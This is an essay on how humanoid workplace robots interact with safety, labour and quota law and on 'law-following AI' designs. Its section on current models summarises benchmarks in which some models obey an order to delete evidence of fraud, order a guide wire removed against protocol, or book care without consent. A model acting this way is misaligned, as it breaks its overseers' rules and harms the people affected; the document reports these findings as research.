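Pressing the emergency stop on a fenced robot arm cuts the power, immediately or after a controlled stop, and brakes then hold the arm in place. A standing humanoid needs its motors to stay upright. Locking its joints isn't enough, because a rigid body on two feet topples when someone bumps into it.

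A robot 1.7 metres tall can fall across about 1.7 metres of floor. If a safety system cuts the robot's power when a person is 1.3 metres away, the robot could fall on them even though the system kept to the separation distance. The robot could also drop what it is carrying, such as a box or a tray of metal parts. Under EU machinery law, a loss of power must not make a machine drop what it is holding, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks.

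Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on. The usual electrical safety standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so a humanoid that freezes upright with its motors powered hasn't completed an emergency stop. The natural solution is a category 1 stop in which the robot puts down its load, kneels or sits, and then loses power.

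If kneeling takes two seconds, a person can walk 3.2 metres before the robot is down, so the robot has to start long before anyone is 1.3 metres away. This is harder at corners, where a person may already be close when they come into view. Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid in September 2026 that it designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*, likened this to cowering, but kneeling also reduces how far the robot can fall.

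The safe state depends on where the robot is and what it is doing. Kneeling is safe in an open aisle but could block a fire exit. If the robot is carrying a cabinet with a worker, letting go or going limp could crush the worker's feet. It should stay powered and hold still until someone else takes its end or it and the worker can lower the cabinet together.

### When the robot sets the pace

A robot can also harm people by working them too hard. A robot that brings a packer a new tote every 45 seconds sets the packer's pace, even if nobody has announced a target.

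California has regulated warehouse quotas since 2022. The law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state's warehouses. They must give each worker a written description of any quota and the possible penalties for missing it. Employers may not set quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules, or punish anyone for missing such a quota. Workers who believe they had such a quota can ask for a copy of it and for 90 days of their own speed data.

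A work rate counts as a quota only if missing it can lead to discipline or other adverse treatment. A robot's delivery rate isn't a quota if packers can let totes pile up without consequences, but it probably becomes one once a manager disciplines them for the pile. In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon had argued that it didn't need to, because it compared workers with their peers instead of setting fixed numbers. A deployer who says "the robot just brings the boxes" would be making a similar argument.

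A reasonable pace can be unlawful if it leaves no time for breaks. California generally requires ten minutes of paid rest for every four hours of work, and a half-hour meal break in shifts of more than five hours. If a packer can handle one tote every 45 seconds and a robot delivers them at that rate throughout eight paid hours, it brings 640. Two rest breaks take 20 minutes, and the packer might spend another 20 going to the toilet and clearing spills. The remaining 440 minutes are enough for 586 totes at the same speed. To finish all 640, the packer would have to speed up to about 41 seconds per tote or skip breaks, so a manager who requires 640 is probably setting an unlawful quota.

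US federal law doesn't require rest breaks for most adult workers, so a robot in another state may have no such rule to follow. In the EU, anyone who works more than six hours a day is entitled to a break, and national law or a collective agreement determines its length. German law requires 30 minutes for shifts of more than six and up to nine hours.

European law also addresses pace directly. The machinery regulation requires manufacturers to reduce fatigue and stress through measures such as "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". The EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety requires employers to adapt work to the individual, partly to ease work done at a predetermined rate. Neither rule sets a maximum number of totes an hour, so an inspector would struggle to prove that 45 seconds is too fast. But both give a vendor good reason to let the worker control the flow. The robot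 could bring the next tote when the packer presses a button, or leave several on a shelf for the packer to take when ready.

The robot also shouldn't catch up on missed deliveries after a break. It would have brought 13 totes during a ten-minute rest, and if it adds them to its deliveries over the next half hour, the packer has to work faster to make up for the rest. A vendor can prevent this with a rule that the robot never exceeds its normal delivery rate to catch up unless the worker asks it to.

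### Leaving dangerous work

Under the EU's framework directive, an employer may not disadvantage workers who leave an area because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Workers who can't reach a supervisor may also take steps to avoid the danger, within the limits of their knowledge and equipment. South Korean and Chinese laws give workers similar rights to stop work and leave.

US federal law sets stricter conditions for refusing work. An OSHA regulation protects workers who refuse a task in good faith because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, if they have no reasonable alternative and no time to get the hazard fixed through normal enforcement. Where possible, they must first have asked the employer to fix it. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory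 floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. Their employer sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

Suppose a packer walks away from a bench because a robot keeps swinging a heavy part past their head. The robot can't tell whether a court would find the danger serious enough to justify leaving, but the same simple precautions make sense either way. The robot should stop moving near the bench, hold its deliveries and tell the supervisor what happened. It shouldn't record the absence as idle time, call the packer back or keep adding totes to the bench. If the danger comes from something else, such as a leaking drum, the robot may be able to take over the task, provided nobody would have to enter the area to rescue it.

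### The dispute over Atlas at Hyundai

Safety law gives workers some protection from robots but rarely gives them a say in whether robots are brought in. Hyundai Motor's South Korean union has tried to get that say by bargaining. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group, which controls the robot maker Boston Dynamics, announced that it would put Atlas humanoids into its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. The robots would first put parts in order for assembly and start trying assembly itself around 2030. The group planned to build 30,000 humanoids a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). 김 (2026), in *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼*, applies the same figure to Atlas and two other Boston Dynamics robots combined, so the number of humanoids may be lower.

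On 22 January the union said that no robot could enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. It estimated that staffing one job around the clock takes three workers and costs about 300 million won a year in total pay, whereas a robot, once bought, needs only maintenance. It also complained that Hyundai had moved production to Georgia, leaving two Korean plants short of work.

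Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won't Strike, So Hyundai's Workers Did It First* reported that the union wanted formal negotiations before robots arrive, protection for workers' incomes and a rise in the retirement age from 60 to 65. The union also asked for fixed monthly salaries for some workers, which would protect their income if robots reduced overtime without replacing anyone. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, suggested that later retirement would keep the company from using unfilled vacancies to shrink its workforce.

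In June, more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, gave 92%. Both can be right if one figure counts all members and the other only those who voted. From 13 to 15 July, each shift stopped work two hours early. The Wall Street Journal called this the car industry's first factory stoppage over humanoid robots, but 虎嗅网 cautioned in *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026) that pay, profit-sharing and retirement were still the main issues. Hyundai denied that the strike was related to humanoids, saying the first ones would go only to the American plant, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*.

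The strikes continued until 21 August, when workers stayed out for a full day for the first time in ten years. By then they had struck 15 times, for a total of 60 hours. Estimates of lost sales range from more than 1 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*) to more than 2.3 trillion won, or about 55,200 vehicles (The Korea Times, 2026, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*).

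Hyundai and the union reached a deal on 25 August. Besides higher pay and bonuses, the company promised to share progress on new businesses and technologies with the union, work with employees to respond to changes in manufacturing, and hire 500 technical workers. Retirement at 65 depends on a change in the law. 최 (2026) reported in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* that members approved the deal with 61.55% of the votes cast. The votes in favour came from 48.4% of all members.

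The reported terms don't include the veto the union had demanded. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) read the deal as a trade between automation and job security. The union did win a promise of information before a date is set for any Atlas robot to arrive in a Korean plant, and it can still strike. Since March 2026, Korean law has recognised disputes over management decisions that affect working conditions, which should make it easier to strike lawfully over robots.

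### Consultation in Germany and the United States

A German employer must tell the works council about plans for new technical equipment or working methods, including the use of AI, early enough for the council's suggestions to affect the plans. They then discuss what the change would mean for workers. The council can bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense. It also has a right of co-determination over how the employer carries out general safety duties, which could include where a robot may walk and how workers can stop it.

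If robots amount to a major change in how the plant operates, an employer with more than 20 employees must also negotiate with the council over whether, when and how to make the change. The council can't block the change, but it can force the employer to agree to a social plan that compensates workers for losses such as lower pay or dismissal. In practice, the council's strongest power is over monitoring equipment, because the robot can't navigate without sensors.

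In the United States, federal law gives workers a comparable say only if they have a union, and only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to one. A unionised employer must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions. The Supreme Court held in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981) that an employer didn't have to bargain over its decision to end part of its business for economic reasons, but did have to bargain over the effects on workers. Whether an employer must bargain over the decision to automate depends on the facts and on the existing contract, but it usually must bargain at least over the effects, such as layoffs, retraining and new safety rules.

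American unions therefore focus on what they can win in a contract. United Auto Workers president Shawn Fain objects less to the technology than to who benefits from it, according to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs*, and the union wants workers to share the gains from automation. General Motors has about 50 robots working alongside people at a Detroit plant and recently laid off more than 1,000 workers who built electric vehicles. The timing explains why the union wants written guarantees, though it doesn't show that the robots replaced those workers.

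The same humanoid could therefore arrive at a German plant after months of talks and at a non-union American warehouse without any. American law does not prevent the deployer from consulting workers there too, and a vendor could make consultation a condition of supply.

### When a robot's arrival breaches an agreement

Introducing a robot can itself breach a collective agreement. If the agreement requires the union's consent before new technology comes in, the deployer breaches it by putting the robot to work without consent, however carefully the robot behaves. If the agreement requires only notice, the deployer breaches it by failing to give notice, and may be able to remedy this by giving notice and waiting. If the agreement doesn't mention technology, introducing the robot probably isn't a breach in itself, although the effects on jobs or hours may breach other clauses.

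American dockworkers have made such a claim. Their contract for ports on the East and Gulf coasts banned fully automated equipment. In June 2024 their union called off talks on a new contract because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to process lorries without union labour. The terminal's operator denied breaking the existing contract. The gate worked as intended, and the dispute was about whether it should have been there.

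Hyundai's case is different because no Atlas has entered a Korean plant. In its January statement, as 김 reported it, the union demanded a right of consent but cited no clause that already gave it one. Without such a clause, the union could strike to win that right but couldn't claim that Hyundai had breached it.

Where a collective agreement has the force of law and requires the union's consent, the robot cannot lawfully do its job until the union agrees. The deployer therefore has to read the agreement before delivery, and the vendor can ask for written confirmation that the deployer has read it before activating the robot.

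## Designs that defer to local law

A law-deferring robot finds the applicable law and treats it as overriding every other instruction. At the German site, for example, it would refuse to log workers' idle minutes without the works council's agreement, whether the order came from a manager or the vendor's specification. Within the law, it does what the deployer asks.

### The argument for law-following AI

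O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make a detailed case for AI systems of this kind. They contrast a law-following AI with an "AI henchman", which serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever the user would benefit and probably get away with it. Some customers would want henchmen, so companies may well build them. Kolt and colleagues defend a similar position, which they call legal alignment. Together the two papers support this argument:

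1. An AI system needs some limit beyond its user's wishes, because some users want harmful things.
2. In a democracy, legitimate institutions make the law. Voters choose the legislators, and courts can strike down statutes that violate the constitution.
3. The law is in writing, in sources that nearly everyone accepts as authoritative. No comparable list of moral principles exists.
4. When people disagree about what the law requires, courts settle the matter.
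5. A vendor's own rules lack these features. A small group of employees writes them, usually with little public input, and no outside body rules on disputes about them.
6. An AI system should therefore refuse illegal acts even when someone instructs it to commit them, and the law is a better basis for refusing than the vendor's values.

To illustrate the fifth step, O'Keefe and colleagues describe Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Google had been trying to make the generator's pictures of people more varied, and critics accused its staff of imposing their politics on everyone else. A legislature can make equally bad choices, but voters can replace its members.

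O'Keefe and colleagues want AI systems to give priority to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, rather than obey every law perfectly. They consider the case for obedience to law strongest for systems that exercise government power. They are unsure how far it extends to private companies, so a warehouse robot isn't their main example. Kolt and colleagues call the law a "lower bound", since a system can obey every law and still treat people badly.

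### What changes when the agent has a body

*Law-Following AI* is about AI agents that work at computers, and a footnote sets robotics aside as a separate field where progress has been slower. Some of its reasoning still applies to robots. In reply to the objection that an AI system is only a tool, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a knife that could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade. They think it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so, and a robot holding a knife is a similar case.

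The case for preventing illegal acts, instead of punishing them afterwards, is stronger for robots than for programs without bodies. Damages can repay a customer whom a program has cheated, but a robot can cause injuries, such as a crushed hand, that money can't undo.

Refusing is harder for a robot than for a program, though. A program can decline to send an email and leave everything as it was, but a robot that refuses partway through carrying a load still has to reach a safe state.

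O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to look up statutes, track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. A robot can't do any of this in the tenth of a second it may have to react when someone steps into its path, so the vendor and the integrator have to research the law on speed and distance in advance.

### How a legal duty can apply to a robot

The law currently places duties on people and organisations, not on robots. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the law-grounding problem. On this view, telling an AI system to follow the law makes little sense, because it has no legal duties to follow.

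One solution is to treat an AI system as breaking the law if it does something that would be illegal for a human. This legal fiction wouldn't require a new legal category, and California and New York already use similar wording in their laws on advanced AI. O'Keefe objects that AI systems may do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, and judges would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. The fiction also fails for laws that apply only to AI, since a human couldn't break them.

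O'Keefe would prefer legislators to make AI systems "legal actors", which have legal duties but not necessarily any rights. A legal person, such as a company, has both. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes similar existing arrangements. Spanish law recognises "entities without legal personhood", including investment funds and the owners' communities of apartment blocks. They have their own tax numbers, and claimants can sue them in their own names. English admiralty procedure allows a claim against a ship. An injured worker might similarly sue a robot and collect damages from a fund that the deployer had set aside. That would settle who pays, but it wouldn't necessarily give the robot a duty to act carefully, just as a ship has no duty to steer carefully even though claimants can sue it.

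Designers can make robots defer to local law without waiting for legislators. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents are becoming "de facto" subjects of law, because their actions either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

Workplace robots need a more specific test than whether a human could lawfully do the same thing. A supervisor who walks past a bench and notices an idle worker breaks no law, but a robot that does the same with a camera may put the employer in breach of Germany's Works Constitution Act. Most rules on recording, safety and pace apply to employers and manufacturers, so the robot should check whether an act would put its deployer or vendor in breach of a legal duty.

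This test can miss acts that would be crimes if a human committed them. Suppose a robot shoves a worker aside to save time, even though the deployer took every reasonable precaution. The deployer may have broken no rule, but a human who shoved the worker would have committed an assault. The robot should therefore also be held to the law that applies to humans, at least for basic crimes against people and property.

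### Whether the law has authority over a robot

A law can impose a duty without deserving obedience. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for legitimacy, known as the service conception of authority. An authority is normally legitimate for a person if obeying it helps them follow the reasons they already have better than using their own judgement would. For example, hikers have reason to get down a mountain alive, and they may be more likely to do so by obeying a guide than by choosing their own routes. Raz thought that a legitimate instruction replaces a person's own assessment of those reasons, so the hiker doesn't weigh the guide's order against the appeal of a short cut.

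Raz was writing about people. A robot probably has no reasons of its own, but its vendor and deployer have reasons not to injure workers or spy on them. Their robot should defer to the law if it would treat workers better by doing so than by relying on its model's judgement.

Whether the law has authority over a robot can depend on the subject. Raz suggested that a government might lack authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs. A legal speed limit can still have authority over a robot that can calculate its own stopping distance to the centimetre, because the people around it need to predict what it will do. If every robot keeps to the limit, a worker can judge when it is safe to cross an aisle. Raz accepted that coordinating people in this way can give a rule authority. Workers also cannot check a robot's claim to know better, whereas others can examine a pharmacologist's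 qualifications.

If legal rules replace other reasons, the software should discard illegal plans before it compares the rest. Software that treats illegality as one drawback among many will break the law whenever the benefit is large enough.

### States without democratic lawmaking

The claim that laws come from legitimate institutions holds at most for democracies, and Kolt and colleagues limit it to democracies under the rule of law. Robots also work in countries such as China, where voters don't choose the national legislature in competitive elections. Even in a democracy, some of the people around a robot can't vote in national elections. A Hungarian citizen working in a German car plant, for example, can vote for the works council but not in federal elections.

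Raz's test doesn't depend on elections. An unelected ministry's fire code can still help people escape a burning building, so a robot that obeys it will protect workers better than one that improvises. If the same ministry orders a deployer to identify union organisers, the deployer has no reason under the test to comply, because complying wouldn't help it treat workers well.

In such a country, a designer has to justify obeying each law separately. Someone at the vendor then decides which foreign laws deserve to be obeyed, although deferring to local law was supposed to take that kind of power away from vendors.

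### Unjust laws and the organiser case

Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned AI system clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about laws that merely reflect inequality, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. They also warn that AI systems could weaken the rule of law by choosing which laws to follow.

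Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher and former justice minister, proposed a limit on deference to unjust law in 1946, after the fall of the Nazi regime. Under Radbruch's formula, enacted law normally prevails even when it is unjust, because people need the law to be predictable. It gives way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. Radbruch also held that a rule whose makers deliberately rejected equality was never law. In the 1990s, German courts drew on the formula to convict border guards who had shot people fleeing East Germany, despite a statute that appeared to allow the shootings.

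A robot that defers to the law could follow this formula without contradiction, because the formula helps define what counts as valid law. But the robot would have to decide what is "intolerable" during a shift, while the German judges had years of evidence and argument and were ruling on a state that no longer existed.

In the union organiser case, much depends on who orders the footage and why. Suppose a court hearing an injury claim orders ten minutes of video of an accident, and the organisers happen to be in the background. The order is reasonable, and the deployer can ask the court's permission to blur the bystanders.

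Suppose a security ministry in a country that bans independent unions demands every recording a robot has made in a workplace canteen. A robot that simply defers to local law would hand over the footage. Radbruch's formula, which denies legal force to extremely unjust laws, probably wouldn't prevent this, because a ban on unions, though unjust, falls well short of the laws Radbruch had in mind. The answer might change if the deployer knew that the organisers faced torture.

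Kolt and colleagues also mention the possibility of aligning AI systems with international human rights even where domestic law violates them. The right to form and join a union is in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so the vendor wouldn't have to invent a standard. But these treaties mainly bind states, and not every state has accepted all of them. Neither the United States nor China, for example, has ratified the ILO's main convention on the right to organise. UN Guiding Principle 23 addresses companies, but it doesn't direct them to break national law. If the robot refused to comply with that law, the police might arrest the site manager.

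The robot may have no chance to refuse to hand over footage, since the deployer's staff can copy it from a server. Once the order arrives, deleting the footage could be a crime, so a robot that defers to the law would have to refuse even if a sympathetic manager asked it to. It can protect the organisers only by acting before the order arrives. If the law allows it to discard images within seconds, and it does so every day, there will be no canteen footage to hand over.

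### Interpreting the law

Written sources don't always settle what a robot should do. For example, the French regulator and the country's highest administrative court disagreed about Amazon's idle-time indicators. If a robot had to log idle time in a French warehouse between the two decisions, it could only have guessed whether this was lawful.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI system could judge whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, so that the system couldn't treat an act as legal because it expected to hide the evidence or bribe the judge. They note that courts are unlikely ever to hear cases about some rules that bind governments. The same is probably true of many minor workplace rules.

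Law-following systems would also magnify the effects of legal mistakes. If one judge misread a statute, every law-following AI in the country might change its behaviour at once. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that panels of randomly chosen judges hear such cases first. A vendor's misreading could spread just as fast, because one software update could make a thousand robots stop using a lawful route.

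Hernandez Delgado warns that a system that follows only the letter of the law may look for the nearest loophole. Under California's quota law, for instance, a robot could avoid announcing any target and deliver totes faster and faster. To follow the spirit of the law, a system has to work out what each rule is for, which takes moral judgement and brings back the disagreements about values that deferring to the law was supposed to avoid.

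The objection shows that a robot needs some moral judgement to follow the law, but not that it needs as much as a robot with no law to guide it. A robot can learn the purpose of a quota law from its text and past cases. If the robot gets the purpose wrong, a court can correct the people responsible for the robot.

### Rules written for partial enforcement

Legislators often write broad rules and expect officials to enforce them selectively. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never breaks the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the concern that automation could give rarely enforced rules an effect legislators never intended. Unions apply pressure by "working to rule", following every regulation exactly to slow a workplace down. A law-deferring robot might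 unintentionally cause the same slowdown every day.

Some of these problems disappear once the robot takes the whole law into account. Many legal systems excuse a person who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. A robot that crosses a forbidden line to reach a collapsed worker may therefore be acting lawfully.

For the remaining cases, O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI system should sometimes be able to take an action that might be illegal, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable. A designer could set the limit according to the harm each rule prevents. The robot might finish a delivery even though the paperwork for its route expired that morning, but take almost no risk of breaking a rule that prevents injuries. The vendor should publish these limits, because by setting them it decides which laws its robots follow most strictly.

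A robot can also obey the law without enforcing it on others. If it reported every worker who propped open a fire door, it would be acting as an inspector and might break the rules on monitoring workers.

### Writing legal rules in logic

A vendor could give the reasoning model the text of the local law and tell it to comply. Another approach is to write the rules in a formal logic, so that a program can work out what the robot must do. Defeasible deontic logic suits this purpose. It is "deontic" because it deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" because a stronger rule can override a conclusion.

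A legal code in this logic consists of facts, rules and a list of priorities between rules. A simple code for the recording case might have two rules:

- **Rule 1:** audio_ban ⇒ O: ¬record ⊗ delete ⊗ report
- **Rule 2:** all_agree ⇒ P: record
- **Priority:** Rule 2 > Rule 1

Here O marks an obligation, P marks a permission, ¬ means "not", and ⊗ means "failing that". Under Rule 1, a robot at a site with an audio ban must not record. If it does record, it must delete the file or, failing that, report it. Under Rule 2, the robot may record if everyone present agrees.

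Given only the audio ban, the program derives that the robot must not record. If everyone agrees to be recorded, Rule 2 takes priority and recording becomes lawful. If the robot records by mistake without anyone's consent, the program derives a duty to delete the file. These repair duties are useful because robots will break rules, and a list of prohibitions doesn't cover what to do next.

Suppose a lawyer adds a third rule that the robot must keep all recordings after an accident. This rule would conflict with the duty to delete. A person has to rank the two duties, as when a designer compares sets of permitted acts. Without a ranking, the program will not derive a duty either to delete the file or to keep it.

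### A simulated arm that follows rules

In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) connected this kind of logic to a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a three-by-three grid. Each run started with the cube in an outer cell and the goal in the cell opposite. The centre cell was off-limits.

A coloured sign could change the rules. When it turned yellow, the arm had to push the cube to a checkpoint before going to the goal. If the cube had stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turned green and entering the centre became legal. If not, the sign turned red and the arm had to stop.

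The arm's planner considered sequences of up to three pushes. A world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions, estimated what the scene would look like after each push. Smaller networks identified the cube's position and the sign's colour from the prediction. The logic program used these facts to determine which pushes were illegal. The arm made the first push of the chosen plan and then planned again.

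Waldner and colleagues ran each version of the system 400 times, using 50 variations of each of eight tasks. The table compares three versions. The compliance figures for the versions that ignored or penalised violations cover only the rule about the centre cell.

| How the planner treated illegal pushes | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that obeyed the law |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the law | 99.8% | About 11% |
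| Counted each violation as a cost, equal to half a cell of progress | 95.8% | About 45% |
| Discarded pushes it predicted to be illegal | 66.2% | 64.7% |

Discarding illegal pushes produced more compliance than penalizing them, as Raz's account would suggest. But fewer runs reached the goal, largely because a violation could turn the sign red and stop the arm.

Most of the remaining violations came from errors in prediction and perception. The system misjudged the cube's position by 3.1 centimetres on average, almost a quarter of a cell, and by at least 19 centimetres, more than a whole cell, in the worst 1% of cases. When Waldner and colleagues gave the planner the cube's true position, compliance rose from 64.7% to 93%. Without perfect perception, adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7%, and more runs reached the goal too. A robot that broke a rule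 on the other 11.3% of its trips would still do so about 23 times in a shift of 200 trips.

Perception errors also wrongly triggered repair duties. In 68 of the 129 cases where the program told the law-following arm to move the cube out of the centre, the cube wasn't there. A workplace robot with the same fault might delete lawful footage or report an offence that nobody had committed.

The arm did respond to changes in the law, pushing the cube into the centre on 7.4% of its opportunities when the sign forbade this and 53.5% when the sign allowed it. In a separate experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule during each run that the cube had to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre when the rule was added in 152 of the 400 runs, including 112 in which it had been there lawfully under a green sign. Under the repair duty, the arm moved the cube out by the next step in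 114 of the 152. A real legislature can avoid putting people in breach without warning by giving notice before a law takes effect.

The compliance rate also depended heavily on how Waldner and colleagues measured it. The rule that the cube must not enter the centre cell could apply to any part of the cube or only to its midpoint, and to its whole path or only to the places where it came to rest. The same runs of the law-following version scored 65.5% on the strictest reading and 97.8% on the most lenient. A rule setting a minimum distance from workers is ambiguous in the same way, because an engineer could measure from the robot's body or from the end of the pole it is carrying. Waldner and colleagues recommend that each rule state how its drafters intended compliance to be measured.

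Checking the law took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push. A person could walk about 20 metres during that planning time, so this planner is far too slow to work near people. The legal reasoning isn't the cause of the delay. The system also logged the rule and the facts behind each decision, so an investigator can tell whether a violation came from bad perception or bad reasoning.

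The experiment provides much less evidence about labour law. A camera can show whether a cube is in a cell, but not whether a works council has approved a device, a quota leaves time for breaks, or a worker consented freely. Someone has to decide whether a danger is "serious" or monitoring is "proportionate" before the logic program has facts to work with. Waldner and colleagues wrote a dozen rules and ranked them where necessary, whereas labour law comes from many statutes, agreements and court decisions, and often nobody has settled which takes priority. The simulation also had no people in it, so it didn't test whether someone could talk the arm into breaking a rule.

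### Whether current models obey rules while they work

Other researchers have tested whether language models obey rules while carrying out tasks. They ran the tests on computers, but a robot's reasoning model is a similar kind of system.

Early results were poor. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested seven models on harmless requests that they could fulfil legally or illegally under EU law. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied with the law in about 55% of runs, and the worst in about 38%. Giving the models the text of the relevant regulation helped but didn't ensure compliance. All seven models are now more than a year old.

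*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested how 11 models released up to December 2025 chose pictures for websites, merchandise and investor presentations. Each copyrighted picture had a similar-looking match in the public domain, so the models could always finish the job legally, but they had to open a file's data to tell which was which. With neutral instructions, the models broke copyright about as often as human volunteers did. When the instructions said to respect copyright, the models were much more likely than the humans to choose a protected picture. Time pressure and users who dismissed the issue increased violations among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

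Compliance depends heavily on the choice of model. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested 12 models as purchasing assistants under identical conditions and found a gap of 46 percentage points between the most and least compliant. Some models treated a regulation as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording didn't sound like a command. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a simulated chief executive ordered models to delete evidence of fraud and violence. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused in all ten runs, Grok-4 refused in five, and Amazon's Nova 2 never refused. A deployer who received the order in the organiser case would therefore have good reason to know how readily its robots' model breaks the law when told to.

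The newest models rarely give in to pressure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that leading models passed at least 93% of tests of resisting unsafe requests and reporting misconduct, and that open-weight models resisted pressure in 75%. These tests used workplace rules, not law. Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model decided for itself that breaking a rule would do no harm. In a simulated resuscitation, a surgeon asked for an electric shock while a guide wire was still in the patient's vein. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 refused, but in 89% of their runs they then ordered someone to pull the wire out so that they could give the shock, although the team's protocol also prohibited removing it.

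Models can also break a rule they have read. In simulated tasks from *BABA-Bench* (2026), models arranged medical care for patients. They read the guidance on when to get consent in 76% of runs, but still often broke it, for example by booking care without the patient's permission. Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that didn't, so the models weren't saving effort by breaking rules.

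A robot might read that the works council must approve any new use of its camera, but fail to recognise a manager's request as a new use. It might also correctly refuse to drive through an aisle where someone is working, but then order the worker out of the way. Deployers should therefore test both whether a robot refuses and what it does afterwards.

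## Designs that follow one fixed specification

A fixed-specification robot follows its vendor's rules the same way at every site. If the vendor prohibits logging workers' idle minutes, the robot declines a manager's order to log them in both California and Germany. If the vendor requires the log, the robot keeps it in both places.

A fixed specification doesn't always produce the same conduct everywhere, though. A robot told to "obey local law" will act differently in Munich and Los Angeles. The specifications that AI companies publish mix rules of this kind with rules that require the same conduct everywhere, so they aren't pure examples of the design.

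### How written rules reach a robot's behaviour

Training is one way to make a model follow its vendor's published rules, since publication alone doesn't ensure that it will. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers in the light of written principles, then trained it on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices became the reward signal for further training. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI taught models the text of the safety rules and trained them to reason about it before answering. Once training has built a rule into a model, workers can't delete it, but the vendor needs more training and testing to change it reliably.

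The vendor can also put the rules in the prompt, the text a model reads before it starts a task. Editing a prompt takes minutes, but the model reads the rules alongside everything else it receives, including words from people who want it to ignore the rules.

A separate checker is harder to manipulate because it doesn't need the conversation as input. Before the robot acts, a second model or a program compares the proposed act with the specification and blocks it if it breaks a rule, as the simulated arm's planner did with illegal pushes. Checkers sometimes allow prohibited acts and block permitted ones. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 acts in a shift, five of which break a rule, and the checker blocks 95% of prohibited acts and 2% of permitted ones. It will block about five acts correctly and 20 wrongly. The crew will mostly see it block permitted acts, so a manager may want to switch it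 off.

### What the published specifications require

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its GPT models should behave in ChatGPT and in the API, which other companies' software uses to access them. The first draft, in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, barred models from promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity. The October 2025 version required models to operate within legal constraints, "including applicable local law for local deployments", consistent with its "red-line principles" (OpenAI, 2025). One red line prohibits using the models for persecution or mass surveillance. This limited the models' deference to local law, so a model could have had grounds to refuse the security ministry in the organiser case.

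The same version ranked instructions on five levels. Root rules ranked highest, and nobody could override them in a conversation. System rules came next, including the rule on applicable laws, and only OpenAI could set or change them. Then came instructions from the developer (here, the company building the robot's software), instructions from the user, and finally guidelines, which context was enough to override.

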